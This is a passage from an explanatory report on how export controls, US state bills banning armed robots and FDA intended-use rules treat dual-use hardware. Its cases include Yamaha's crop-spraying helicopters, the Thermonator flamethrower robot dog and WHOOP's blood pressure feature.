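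The lists also make sensible exemptions for some equipment based on its purpose, so they are not purely a test of hardware. The UK list leaves out handguns specially designed for slaughtering livestock or tranquillising animals, and smooth-bore guns for seismic testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) added the slaughter of domestic animals to an exclusion in the shotgun entry, because farmers often use shotguns for this.

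### Why published software falls outside the controls

The American regulations do not apply to most published software, meaning software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. ArduPilot, the free autopilot that has flown both crop sprayers and attack drones, is on a public website, so sending a copy abroad generally needs no licence, although exporting a drone that runs it may need one.

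The exclusion exists partly because requiring a licence for one copy achieves nothing when a foreign army can download another. In the United States it also reflects the constitutional protection of speech, since requiring permission to publish code comes close to requiring permission to publish a book. The regulations still cover some published encryption software, as well as files on the internet that are ready for a 3D printer or machine tool to make the frame or receiver of certain guns.

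Similarly, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) doesn't require authorisation for technical assistance that consists of passing on information in the public domain.

An engineer who adds a bomb-release routine to a free, published autopilot and emails the result to one customer may need a licence, because the new routine isn't published. Publishing it would largely remove that problem, which creates an odd incentive, though most companies don't want to give their work to competitors. US rules also restrict American engineers from knowingly supporting certain foreign weapons programmes, even if the code is public and no controlled item changes hands.

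### What the seller knows about the buyer

Exporters can ship the 16-litre sprayer from the United States to most farms without a licence. But American end-use rules require a licence for any item if the exporter knows that the recipient will use it in a drone of any range to deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Other rules cover long-range drones in particular countries and military uses in places such as Russia and China.

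"Knows" here includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. A sales manager who tells staff not to ask what a drone is for therefore makes the company's position worse.

BIS publishes a list of red flags that should prompt an exporter to ask questions. They include a customer who won't discuss the end use, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, an offer of cash for something that buyers normally finance, refusal of routine training, and a freight company named as the final destination. For a farm drone, an example might be a new trading firm that orders 50 sprayers, declines the nozzles and asks only how much weight the frame can lift. This would not prove anything, because the firm may be buying for a dealer who already has nozzles. The exporter has to ask, and must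 hold the sale or apply for a licence if the answers don't resolve the doubt.

BIS can also settle the question itself by notifying a company that a particular item, buyer or destination requires a licence, after which the company can't plead ignorance. This power is useful when officials have intelligence they don't want to reveal, but the secrecy may also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether they have used it well.

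Export controls now affect AI models as well as drones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such measures are in practice a licensing system for AI models.

Restricted-party lists remove most of the guesswork about buyers, because a seller can easily check a name against them. In December 2020 the Commerce Department added the Chinese drone maker DJI to the best known of these, the Entity List, citing surveillance and human rights abuses in China. An American company then needed a licence to sell DJI even an ordinary chip, although American farmers could still buy DJI's sprayers. But a listed buyer can quickly register a new company under another name,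 and the government then has to discover it.

### Article 4 of the European regulation

In the European Union, officials and exporters share this work. Under Article 4 of the EU's regulation, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted dual-use item if the authorities have informed it that the item is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, for a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. Member states may also require it when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

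The definition of "military end-use" is narrow. It covers incorporating an item into listed military equipment and using it to develop, make or maintain such equipment, but it doesn't mention use by an army. Suppose an embargoed army buys a hundred small sprayers and uses them, unmodified, to carry ammunition to the front. Nobody has built the drones into anything, so Article 4 may not apply, even if the seller knows the plan. If a workshop first fits each drone with a bomb rack, the case for control is much stronger. Sanctions on particular countries, especially Russia, cover much of this gap, and Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security.

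American law once had a different kind of gap. In June 2003 a New Zealander reported buying American components to show that a terrorist could build a cruise missile. GAO found the exports were legal. The end-use rule then applied only to 12 named missile projects and 20 countries, so it did not cover a private person in a friendly country. Commerce officials said they would have to wait until the missile was misused. The present rule would cover a similar buyer who planned to deliver a chemical weapon, if the seller knew of the plan. It might well still not cover a private missile with ordinary explosives.

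### Yamaha's helicopters

The best-documented case of a farm drone raising these fears involves the RMAX, an unmanned crop-spraying helicopter made by Japan's Yamaha Motor. In December 2005, customs officers in Nagoya stopped one on its way to China because its documents were insufficient. *Japan's Robo-Copter Bust* (2006) says that more than 200 police raided the company's offices the following month. It quotes a Japanese newspaper's report that the helicopter had satellite navigation and an autopilot and could follow a programmed route out of sight.

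Japan required permission to export remote-controlled helicopters because of what they could do. The Japan Times' *Yamaha blunder shows firms lacking info are security risks* (2006) explains that they faced strict curbs as possible platforms for chemical weapons. Shinzo Abe, then the government's chief spokesman, said they could carry weapons of mass destruction, according to VOA's *Japanese Police Raid Yamaha Over Helicopter Sales to China*.

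The buyer added to the case against Yamaha. The Japan Times' *Yamaha tied to sensitive China exports* (2006) cites investigators who said Yamaha had tried to send the helicopter through Hong Kong to a Beijing company with close ties to the Chinese army. Yamaha said it did not consider the export illegal. It acknowledged nine earlier sales, all to an aerial service company, but according to The Japan Times' *Yamaha probed over China exports*, investigators counted 11 and traced one to Poly Technologies, another firm with military links.

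None of these reports establishes that the Chinese army put a weapon on an RMAX. The case was about permission to export, so the authorities didn't need to show harm or even a plan to cause it. This is the main advantage of a hardware rule for a prosecutor. The rule can also seem harsh, since a company may break the law by selling a crop sprayer to someone who wants to spray crops.

Police arrested three Yamaha Motor employees in February 2007, and the company apologised in *On the Arrest of Company Employees* (2007). The trade ministry imposed an administrative sanction in May, and the company admitted "shortcomings" in its export procedures in *Notice concerning the administrative sanction* (2007). The Mail & Guardian had reported the maximum criminal penalties as five years in prison and a fine of two million yen, then about $17,500. That fine was almost certainly much less than the price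 of one helicopter, so the threat of prison and the loss of export business must have been the main deterrents.

### Catching diversion after the sale

Customs stopped the last RMAX at the port. Once a drone has left the country, governments are much less likely to find out what happens to it. GAO examined about 2,500 missile-related licences that the Commerce Department issued between 1998 and 2002 and found that officials had visited the buyer in about one per cent of cases. The State Department checked four of its 786 licences for cruise missiles, drones and related technology, and three of those checks had unfavourable results. Four checks are far too few to estimate how common diversion was, but the results were a good reason to do more.

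Investigators told GAO that customs inspectors aren't engineers, that uncontrolled parts resemble controlled ones, and that shipping papers don't show what a component will be used to build. Criminal cases also required proof that the exporter knew the law and meant to break it. By October 2003, customs had completed two drone investigations, both about suspected diversion to Pakistan. One found no violation, and the other led to a guilty plea and prison terms of 24 and 30 months for two defendants.

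A wilful violation of the Commerce Department's rules can now bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and the department can impose civil fines without proving intent. Actual sentences are usually far shorter. In July 2024 a federal court in Brooklyn sentenced Kristina Puzyreva to two years for laundering money in a scheme that sent American electronics to Russia, including components for drones and guided missiles.

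Small electronic parts are probably the hardest to control, because they are cheap, numerous and useful in almost everything. A dealer's order for 20 Nvidia boards, the kind found in both the Zaporizhzhia drone and the South Dakota weed sprayer, looks much like an order from a robotics club. Whole drones are also hard to control. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but soldiers on both sides kept flying its drones, which volunteers and traders could buy in other countries.

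### Designing to the limit

Manufacturers sometimes design products to stay under an export-control threshold. In 2003 Gormley and Speier mentioned the practice of "dumbing down" exports to satisfy missile controls. India and Russia long advertised their BrahMos cruise missile with a range of 290 km, just under the MTCR's 300 km threshold, and extended the range after India joined the regime in 2016. The clearest recent example is Nvidia's A800 chip. In 2022 the United States restricted AI chips that combined high performance with a data connection of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then sold China the A800, a version of its A100 with the connection cut to 400. The government rewrote the rule a year later to cover the A800.

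The evidence for farm drones is weaker. DJI has sold a sprayer, the Agras T20, with a tank of exactly 20 litres, so it is not covered by a rule for systems of more than 20 litres. But export law may not have influenced the tank's size, since 20 is a round number that any designer might choose and DJI also sells a 40-litre model.

An honest exporter can also ship a product that later crosses the threshold. Commerce officials told GAO that a foreign buyer could upgrade such a product after export, and gave the example of software that needed no licence until somebody added an upgrade card. For a sprayer, the upgrade could be as simple as a larger tank from a local plastics shop.

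## Can a law ban armed robots without banning useful ones?

Export controls don't affect someone who buys a motorised mount and a rifle in the same town and bolts them together. Several US states have considered bills to prohibit that, and most define an armed robot in nearly the same words. A recent example, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, would make it a crime to knowingly build, alter, sell, hand over, possess or use a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon".

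H.5444 defines a robotic device as one that can move, navigate or fly and that works at a distance from its operator or supervisor, either on command or by reacting to its sensors. The bill sets no minimum distance, and "movement" probably includes swivelling, so a motorised mount on a tripod would count. The bill defines a weapon as anything "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury" to people, and gives as examples firearms, chemical agents or irritants, kinetic impact projectiles (such as rubber bullets), weaponised lasers and explosive devices.

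The words "equipped or mounted" cover what is on the robot now, not what its owner could add. A bare mount is therefore legal even if the owner keeps a rifle in the next room. Aiming software, which the bill doesn't mention, is also legal. This leaves most of the robotics industry unaffected, but police can act only once someone has assembled the armed robot.

### A list joined to a purpose

The definition of a weapon combines a hardware list with a test of the designer's purpose. Because the list includes firearms, prosecutors don't have to argue about whether a manufacturer designed a hunting rifle to kill deer or people. The purpose test covers devices that legislators didn't think of, such as a bladed robot arm built to stab people.

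How the two parts fit together is less clear. Either everything on the list counts as a weapon, whatever its designer intended, or the list only gives examples of things designed to hurt people. "Firearms" suggests the first reading, but "weaponized lasers" suggests the second, because the adjective excludes a laser built for weeding.

John Gaskey, a Republican and the only member of the Massachusetts House to vote against H.5444, evidently prefers the first. According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, Gaskey said the bill would stop farmers from spraying their fields by drone because it would ban spreading a chemical agent that way.

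Gaskey is probably wrong about how a court would read the bill. A herbicide sprayer is designed to kill weeds, and "chemical agents or irritants", in a list with firearms and explosives, most naturally means things like tear gas. But a farmer who could face prison might want more certainty, which the bill could provide with one sentence exempting licensed pesticide spraying. A state could tie the exemption to existing licences. California, for example, requires drone pilots to hold a certificate for pest control (California Senate Committee on Public Safety, 2024).

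### Penalties, exemptions and a stalled bill

Under H.5444, a first offence carries up to five years in prison, and the offender must serve at least 18 months before parole or probation. A fourth offence carries 10 to 15 years. The same minimum applies whether someone builds a self-aiming rifle, like the ChatGPT turret, or tapes a can of pepper spray to a toy drone. People harmed by a violation could also sue.

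A separate clause prohibits using any robot, armed or not, to threaten to commit a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them. It depends on what the user does, so it covers an owner who drives a weeding robot at a neighbour. A first offence carries a sentence of at most two and a half years, with no minimum.

The bill exempts the US Defense Department, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence companies working under a federal contract. The state's attorney general could also grant waivers to defence companies and to developers of technology that prevents people from arming robots, as well as for education or entertainment. No waiver is available for farming or firefighting, so if a court did decide that some agricultural device was a weapon, a farmer could not get permission to use it.

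The exemption for police training seems to contain a drafting mistake. Clause (i) allows police to use armed robots against explosives, and clause (ii) allows them to destroy property in an emergency. Clause (iii) allows training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", so it refers to itself and leaves out bomb disposal. The legislators almost certainly meant (i) and (ii).

The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 on 20 May 2026 by 155 votes to 1. Members had filed similar legislation in every session since 2017, according to Young's *Mass. House approves \`weaponized' drone bill*. The bill went to the Senate's Ways and Means committee on 21 May, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) records no action since. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's briefing, said the formal session would end on 31 July and suggested that legislators might instead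 add the ban to a large economic development bill. But MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary (S.3228)* (2026), from a Boston-area planning agency, lists no such ban in the Senate's version. Negotiators have until 5 January 2027 to settle that bill, so the ban could still return, though it probably won't this session.

### A robot dog with a flamethrower

The hardest case for these definitions is the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back that the American company Throwflame sells for under $10,000. Lieber Institute's *Flamethrowers* (2024), an article from the US military academy at West Point, describes it as remotely controlled, with a camera and obstacle avoidance. Throwflame sells it for jobs such as wildfire control and farming. Instead of sending a person with a torch, a crew might use it to burn a strip of dry grass ahead of a wildfire, so that the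 fire has no fuel when it reaches the strip.

In January 2025 Senator Michael Moore filed an earlier Massachusetts bill, S.1208, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025). Its definition matched the one in H.5444 except that its list of weapons included flamethrowers, so it would probably have banned the Thermonator. Throwflame could have argued that the list covers only flamethrowers designed for use on people, and that it designed the machine to burn brush. But hardly anyone sells flamethrowers designed for use on people, and courts usually avoid readings that leave a word with almost no effect. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, also assumed that the bill covered such machines. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reports that one of the company's lawyers told legislators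 that people were "selling flamethrower-equipped robots" and that the bill addressed this misuse.

H.5444 doesn't mention flamethrowers, so a prosecutor would have to prove what the Thermonator was designed to do. The prosecutor could point out that German troops used flamethrowers in France in 1915 and that American troops used them as late as the Vietnam War. But armies also used them to clear vegetation, and the United States effectively gave them up in 1978. Throwflame could point to its advertising and to customers who burn fields. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in favour of the defendant, so the Thermonator would probably be legal in Massachusetts under H.5444.

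The robot would probably stay legal even if a buyer wanted it to burn down a rival's barn, because the definition depends on the designer's purpose, not the buyer's. The clause on threats would apply if the buyer used the robot to threaten the rival, and ordinary arson law would apply if the buyer set the fire.

The omission may not have been deliberate. Flamethrowers disappeared from the list in October 2025, when the legislature's Joint Committee on the Judiciary replaced two House bills with its own draft, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2025). The committee gave no reason in its report. But its draft from the previous session, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2024), had the same title and the same shorter list. Much of the 2025 draft repeats that text word for word, so the committee most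 likely reused it. A defence lawyer would still tell the jury that legislators saw the word and removed it.

### California adds exemptions

California's AB 2681 passed the state Assembly in 2024 by 71 votes to 0. Akilah Weber, then an Assembly member, authored the bill, and Boston Dynamics sponsored it. The original version used much the same definition as the Massachusetts bills and set a fine of $1,000 to $5,000.

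The analysis for the California Senate Committee on Public Safety raised two cases in which the bill might prohibit something harmless. The bill exempted companies that already had a Defense Department contract to make robots, but a new firm would need to build an armed prototype before it could win one. The bill might also have outlawed BattleBots, a competition in which remote-controlled machines attack each other with flamethrowers, blades and other weapons.

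Legislators responded by adding exemptions. The later text, in AGORA's *California AB 2681 (Weapons Robotic Devices 2024)* (2024), exempts firms developing a robot solely to win a military contract, if they are registered as federal suppliers. It lets competitors arm a robot built for an organised event, but only if the robot is not autonomous and carries no firearm. Academic research and film props that fire blanks are also exempt. Legislators also reduced the fine to between $100 and $2,000, and narrowed the general phrase to devices "specifically designed" to cause death, incapacitation or great bodily injury.

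Legislators also added flamethrowers to the list of weapons, but they made no exemption for burning brush. Exemptions went mostly to people whom somebody had thought of during the hearings. Broad bans with exceptions generally have this weakness, because a small trade without a lobbyist may learn about the bill only after it passes. A permit system would depend less on legislators' foresight. California already has one for flamethrowers that people carry, and could have extended it to ones on robots.

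The bill passed both chambers without a "no" vote, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024 because of its effect on the police. Weber, by then State Senator Weber Pierson, tried again in January 2025 with a much weaker bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025) would have banned operating an armed robot but not selling one. It exempted all federal, state and local government employees acting within the scope of their jobs. The bill failed on 2 February 2026.

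SB 93 would probably have treated the Thermonator more sensibly than AB 2681. SB 93's amended definition appears to drop the long list and cover "a firearm or other deadly weapon", along with devices specifically designed to incapacitate. In assault cases, California courts treat an ordinary object as a deadly weapon if someone uses it in a way likely to kill or seriously injure. If they applied that approach here, a Thermonator would be legal when burning dry grass but not when chasing a trespasser.

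### New York, and the federal rule for drones

New York legislators proposed a similar ban in 2025, with penalties of $25,000 to $100,000. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reported that social media videos of robots with flamethrowers partly inspired the bill, although the article doesn't list flamethrowers among the prohibited weapons. It also described a stricter Montana proposal that would have applied to police, and a Rhode Island proposal to stop police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, even unarmed ones. None of these bills had passed when the article was published.

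Federal law already covers armed drones, though not robots on the ground. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits operating a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The civil penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. The Act uses the definition of a dangerous weapon from the law on weapons in federal buildings. That definition includes any device or substance used for, or "readily capable of", causing death or serious bodily injury.

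That is mostly a hardware test, since a device can qualify whatever its designer intended. It is also so broad that a tank of concentrated pesticide might qualify. The breadth is tolerable because the FAA can authorise particular uses, and it already approves crop-spraying drones under separate rules.

Throwflame also makes the TF-19 WASP, a flamethrower that attaches to a drone and reportedly shoots flames 25 feet. The federal rule almost certainly covers the WASP, but not the Thermonator, which walks rather than flies.

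| Text | Words that matter most | A Thermonator clearing brush |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S.1208 | Names flamethrowers | Probably banned |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | "Designed to" injure a person; doesn't name flamethrowers | Probably allowed |
| California AB 2681, as amended | "Specifically designed" to injure a person; names flamethrowers | Probably banned, though "specifically" helps the owner |
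| California SB 93, as amended | "Firearm or other deadly weapon" | Probably allowed |
| Federal drone rule | "Readily capable of" causing death or serious injury | Not covered, because it doesn't fly |

The other machines are easier to classify. All four state texts ban a civilian's remotely operated rifle mount and allow the fire hose. The herbicide sprayer is probably legal too, despite Gaskey's objection. The federal rule would cover the rifle if it were mounted on a drone.

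### The robot makers' pledge

In 2022, after a video of a rifle on a robot dog spread online, six robot makers voluntarily promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. The letter made exceptions for military uses, and because it covered only general-purpose robots, it did not rule out machines built as weapons from the start.

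Ghost Robotics was not among the six signatories. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, notes that the company had already built a robot dog with a rifle and marketed it to the military. The signatories therefore had a commercial reason to want a law, since a ban on civilian use would bind their customers and competitors. AB 2681's author argued openly that pictures of armed robots hurt the industry.

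Boston Dynamics enforces its promise through its terms of sale, which forbid "any attempted weaponization of the robot", and says it will revoke the licence of a customer who arms one. This is a stronger threat than an AI company can make about a downloaded model, because a robot's owner needs repairs and spare parts. But the company first has to find out that a robot has been armed, and someone who buys one second-hand may never have agreed to the terms.

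None of the published accounts cited here identifies the maker of the robot that carries the Thermonator's flamethrower, but its weight is a clue. The robot and flamethrower together weigh less than 40 pounds (18 kg). Boston Dynamics' Spot alone weighs about 32 kg, and ANYbotics' four-legged robot is heavier. Among the signatories, only Unitree makes a robot dog light enough. Its Go2 weighs about 15 kg and looks much like the Thermonator. But other companies make small robot dogs too, so this doesn't prove that the robot is Unitree's. Even if it is, Throwflame could have bought it from a dealer without Unitree knowing the purpose.

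### Should the police be exempt?

Newsom objected that AB 2681 "would also prohibit beneficial law enforcement use". His *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024) gave the example of a robot that uses less-lethal force, such as tear gas, to drive an armed suspect out of a building. The bill did allow officials to use armed robots to dispose of bombs and, when there was a deadly threat, to destroy property. Police groups had opposed the bill at the last minute, according to Audacy's *Gov. Newsom vetoes killer drone ban bill*. DroneXL's *California Governor Vetoes Ban on Armed Police Drones* (2024) reported that Weber felt "blindsided".

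The best argument for an exception is that a robot can take a risk in an officer's place. An officer who enters a room with an armed suspect may shoot out of fear, whereas a robot's operator can wait. In 2016, after a gunman killed five officers in Dallas and barricaded himself, police killed him with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot. The police chief said that other options would have exposed officers to grave danger.

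Opponents doubt that such uses would stay rare. The digital rights group EFF argues that police equipment reserved for extreme situations tends to spread to everyday ones. The Policing Project adds that officers may use force more readily when they see a person only on a screen, and that weapons may misfire or hackers may take control. These are mostly predictions, since Dallas was a single case, but they persuaded San Francisco's supervisors to reverse a late 2022 vote that let police use robots for deadly force. The reversal came within days, after a public backlash.

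The chief executive of Skydio, a major seller of police drones, has also signalled more openness to arming them in some contexts, according to EFF. Wisconsin made operating a weaponised drone a felony in 2014, exempting the armed forces but not the police, and California requires local elected officials to approve armed drones and robots before police acquire them. Guariglia (2026) therefore slightly overstates the lack of protection in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, which says that no US laws protect people from armed police drones and robots.

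H.5444 would leave Massachusetts police with nearly the same exceptions that Newsom rejected. In an emergency, the bill permits only "the destruction of property," although supporters and newspapers have described its allowance for "imminent threats" as if it covered any emergency. Police could use a robot to blow open a door and reach a hostage, but not to repeat what Dallas police did. They also could not send in a robot with tear gas, because the bill lists irritants as weapons. H.5444 requires a warrant for armed robots wherever an officer would need one, whereas S.1208 applied that rule to all police robots, including those that only carry cameras.

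A legislature could allow police robots to carry irritants in a siege while still banning firearms and explosives used against people. This would address Newsom's objection without permitting a robot to kill. EFF would presumably reply that tear gas is the kind of tool whose use spreads to ordinary protests, so the exception would need to be limited to specific equipment and to situations where an armed person has barricaded themselves in.

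## Why do medical device rules depend on what the maker claims?

The armed-robot bills leave prosecutors to work out what a designer meant a machine to do. Medical regulators have far more practice at this. Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an instrument or machine is a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many such devices before anyone may sell them.

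The FDA regulates medical products and doesn't apply the last part of that definition to rifles, although it literally covers them. The fire hose and the herbicide sprayer aren't medical devices either. But the same motorised mount could become one if its maker fitted a laser and sold it for removing skin lesions.

A regulator can't judge whether a product works without knowing what it is for. A scale that is wrong by half a kilogram is fine for a dieter but dangerous for calculating a newborn's dose of medicine. A seller's claims can even make a food legally a drug. In 1963 a federal court in Michigan treated honey as a drug because its seller had promoted it as a cure for various diseases.

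### Claims, design and circumstances

eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) gives the text of the main rule, 21 CFR 801.4. Intended use means the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Officials and juries ask what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence, so a maker's private thoughts matter less than its conduct. The evidence can include what the maker says, how it designs the product, and the circumstances in which it sells it.

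Some companies wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused in its *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), pointing out that the Act uses the word "intended", not "claimed". Four Supreme Court justices had made the same point in a 2000 dissent, although the majority left the question open. The FDA's stronger argument is the practical one that, if only claims counted, a company could avoid regulation by making no claims or false ones.

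A product's design can contradict its label. FDA gives the example of a stent, a small tube that holds a vessel open, sized for a different part of the body than the one on its label. Another example is a spacer that supposedly releases one liquid but has holes sized for a thicker one containing a different drug. A product's ingredients can also contradict its label. A court decided that a pet-food additive sold to reduce odour was a drug, largely because it contained an antibiotic that killed bacteria in the animals' mouths and guts.

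When a company submits software with a medical function locked, the FDA may not review that function, but the company needs any required authorisation before unlocking it. This approach is sensible for medical software, but it would be risky for a rifle mount with a disabled automatic-fire mode, because the owner could enable that mode without going back to a regulator.

Intended use can also change after a product leaves the factory. If a shop buys reading lamps and sells them as a treatment for acne, the shop becomes responsible for labelling them for that use.

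### What doctors may do with an authorised device

Off-label use means using an authorised product for a purpose that its authorised labelling doesn't include. For example, a surgeon might put a stent authorised for bile ducts into a leg artery. This is generally legal, because Congress has told the FDA not to interfere with a doctor's choice of a legally marketed device for a patient. But if the manufacturer promotes the stent for arteries, it gives the stent a new intended use, which needs its own authorisation.

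The rules are harder to apply when a manufacturer says nothing about arteries but knows from its sales that surgeons are using the stent there. Before 2021, the regulation required a manufacturer that knew of another use to supply labelling for it. Read literally, this requirement was almost impossible to meet, because the company couldn't lawfully add an unauthorised use to the label.

The FDA proposed new wording in 2015 and issued a final rule in 2017, but it delayed that rule after a petition and eventually withdrew the relevant parts. Under the version that took effect in September 2021, a firm is not regarded as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use its device that way.

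Because of the word "solely", the FDA can still count a company's knowledge of an unapproved use alongside other evidence, such as a sales script about arteries or a stent in artery sizes. Washington Legal Foundation (2022), which argues that companies should be free to meet off-label demand, reads the FDA's comments to mean that sales and distribution data are not enough by themselves. The FDA also doesn't count safety warnings that a company sends to doctors about an unapproved use. This exception is useful because a company that learned of a danger would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about it.

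The 2021 protection applies only when health care providers use a product that is already legal to sell for at least one medical use. It doesn't protect the maker of an unauthorised gadget when ordinary customers start using the gadget to manage an illness.

### How purpose and risk set the class

The United States divides devices into three classes. Most class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need only basic controls, including registration and proper labelling. Class II devices, such as blood pressure monitors, usually need clearance, which a company gets by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, normally supported by clinical trials.

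Intended use comes first in this process because a new device can be equivalent only to an existing device with the same intended use. Hardware comes next, and if the new device uses different technology, that technology must not raise different questions of safety. A cuff and an optical sensor that both measure blood pressure can therefore have the same intended use but need different evidence.

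A new device with no equivalent starts in class III, however harmless it is, until the FDA moves it to a lower class. That is probably why the FDA accused a fitness band's maker of lacking the kind of approval a pacemaker needs.

### One wristband, two readings

The company was WHOOP, which sells screenless fitness bands. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature uses an optical sensor to record blood flow at the wrist during sleep. According to WHOOP's *Blood Pressure Insights*, the user first enters three readings from an ordinary cuff, and the software then gives one blood pressure estimate each morning. SGB Media reports that the company trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members.

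In its *Warning Letter* (2025) to WHOOP, dated 14 July, the FDA argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It also cited other evidence of WHOOP's intent, including a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones and a statement that higher blood pressure "may be an indicator of poor sleep". WHOOP's website had also promised "medical-grade" insights. The company's disclaimers didn't change the FDA's position, and the agency had evidence that some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

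The FDA also argued that the feature was too risky to count as a wellness product. Someone with high blood pressure might get a falsely low estimate, feel reassured and delay treatment, which could end in a stroke or heart attack.

The letter was formally about intent, but it relied on all three kinds of test. The phrase "inherently associated" works almost like a hardware test, because it covers any machine that produces a certain number. The argument about strokes is a consequence test based on probable harm.

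Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, objects that the "inherent" argument would make every bathroom scale a medical device, since doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. This is a good objection to that argument taken alone, though a scale is less likely than a wristband to falsely reassure someone about their heart. Karow, who advises device companies, also criticises WHOOP for selling the feature in its most expensive subscription, next to heart features that the FDA had cleared. This encouraged customers to see blood pressure as another medical function while the company told the FDA that it wasn't one.

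The lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) also called the FDA's approach aggressive in *Blood Pressure Rising*, and noted that Robert F. Kennedy, the health secretary, had told Congress weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. WHOOP cited the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which does not count software as a device if it is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. In August the company refused to disable the feature (Bloomberg Law, *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025).

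The FDA changed its position on 6 January 2026, and its *General Wellness* (2026) now allows non-invasive products to estimate blood pressure if the output is solely for wellness. A company must validate any values that resemble clinical ones. It must not refer to diagnostic thresholds, guide treatment, or claim that the product is "medical grade" or replaces an authorised device. One of the FDA's examples, a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, closely resembles WHOOP's product.

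Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said on television that the "only stipulation" was about claims that a product is medical grade. JD Supra's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* points out that the guidance is more complicated. A company that followed only Makary's summary could easily break the rule on alerts.

The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) cites WHOOP's changes to the product and labelling and the new guidance, but doesn't list the changes. Most of the details come from public statements and WHOOP's own pages.

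| | July 2025 | Late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and method | Optical sensor, calibrated with a cuff; one estimate a day | No reported change |
| Display | Gauge with coloured zones showing a target range | WHOOP moved the boundaries on the dial so that it wouldn't seem to classify blood pressure clinically |
| Label | "Medical-grade" insights, with disclaimers | WHOOP had removed "medical-grade" from its description of the feature, but not from every page |
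| FDA policy | Blood pressure estimates are inherently diagnostic and not low-risk | Allowed for wellness if non-invasive and validated, without medical claims |
| Statute and 21 CFR 801.4 | In force | No relevant change |

A WHOOP spokesperson described the dial change to MedTech Dive, and the company told Fierce Biotech that its modifications were "purely visual". Karow had found in January that WHOOP had dropped the "medical-grade" claim for this feature but had otherwise changed little. On 24 June, a week after the FDA closed the case, WHOOP still offered "medical-grade health and performance insights" as part of the subscription on its page *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery*, and listed the blood pressure feature among them. The page was probably just out of date, because it also still included a statement that the FDA considered the feature an unapproved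 medical device.

The FDA said only that it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified version. It did not decide that the feature isn't a medical device. Guidance doesn't bind the agency, so a later commissioner could reverse the policy without going to Congress.

The danger that the FDA described in 2025 is that a falsely low number may reassure someone with hypertension, and the gauge's colours and shape have little to do with that. Validation is the condition that best addresses this danger, but FDA staff said at a public briefing on the guidance that there were "no specific requirements" for it. A manufacturer may do its own testing, and the agency may ask for a summary if the results aren't public. The law firm Covington also points out the difficulty that a company has to validate its values but may not advertise them as clinically accurate.

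The rules on notifications depend even more on wording. Doctors commonly use 100 beats per minute as the threshold for an abnormally fast resting heart rate. At the same briefing, FDA staff said a wellness product may send a notification at that threshold, as long as it doesn't show the number or name the condition. It can tell users that their heart rate was high and that they should see a doctor if this is unexpected. The user learns nearly the same thing either way. The restriction may still discourage people from diagnosing themselves, but it doesn't change how often the sensor is wrong.

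### When the skin decides

A wellness purpose is not enough if the product itself is risky. The FDA's guidance includes a low-risk test that is mostly about hardware. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls.

The clearest example is a wearable that estimates blood glucose so that healthy people can see how they respond to food. Its maker warns people with diabetes not to use it and makes no medical claims, so its purpose qualifies as wellness. But the policy doesn't cover it because its microneedles penetrate the outer layer of the skin. An optical sensor that displayed the same number for the same purpose could qualify. The FDA applies the same distinction to skin exfoliators. One that only smooths the skin can qualify, but one meant to help a drug pass through the skin's outer layer counts as invasive.

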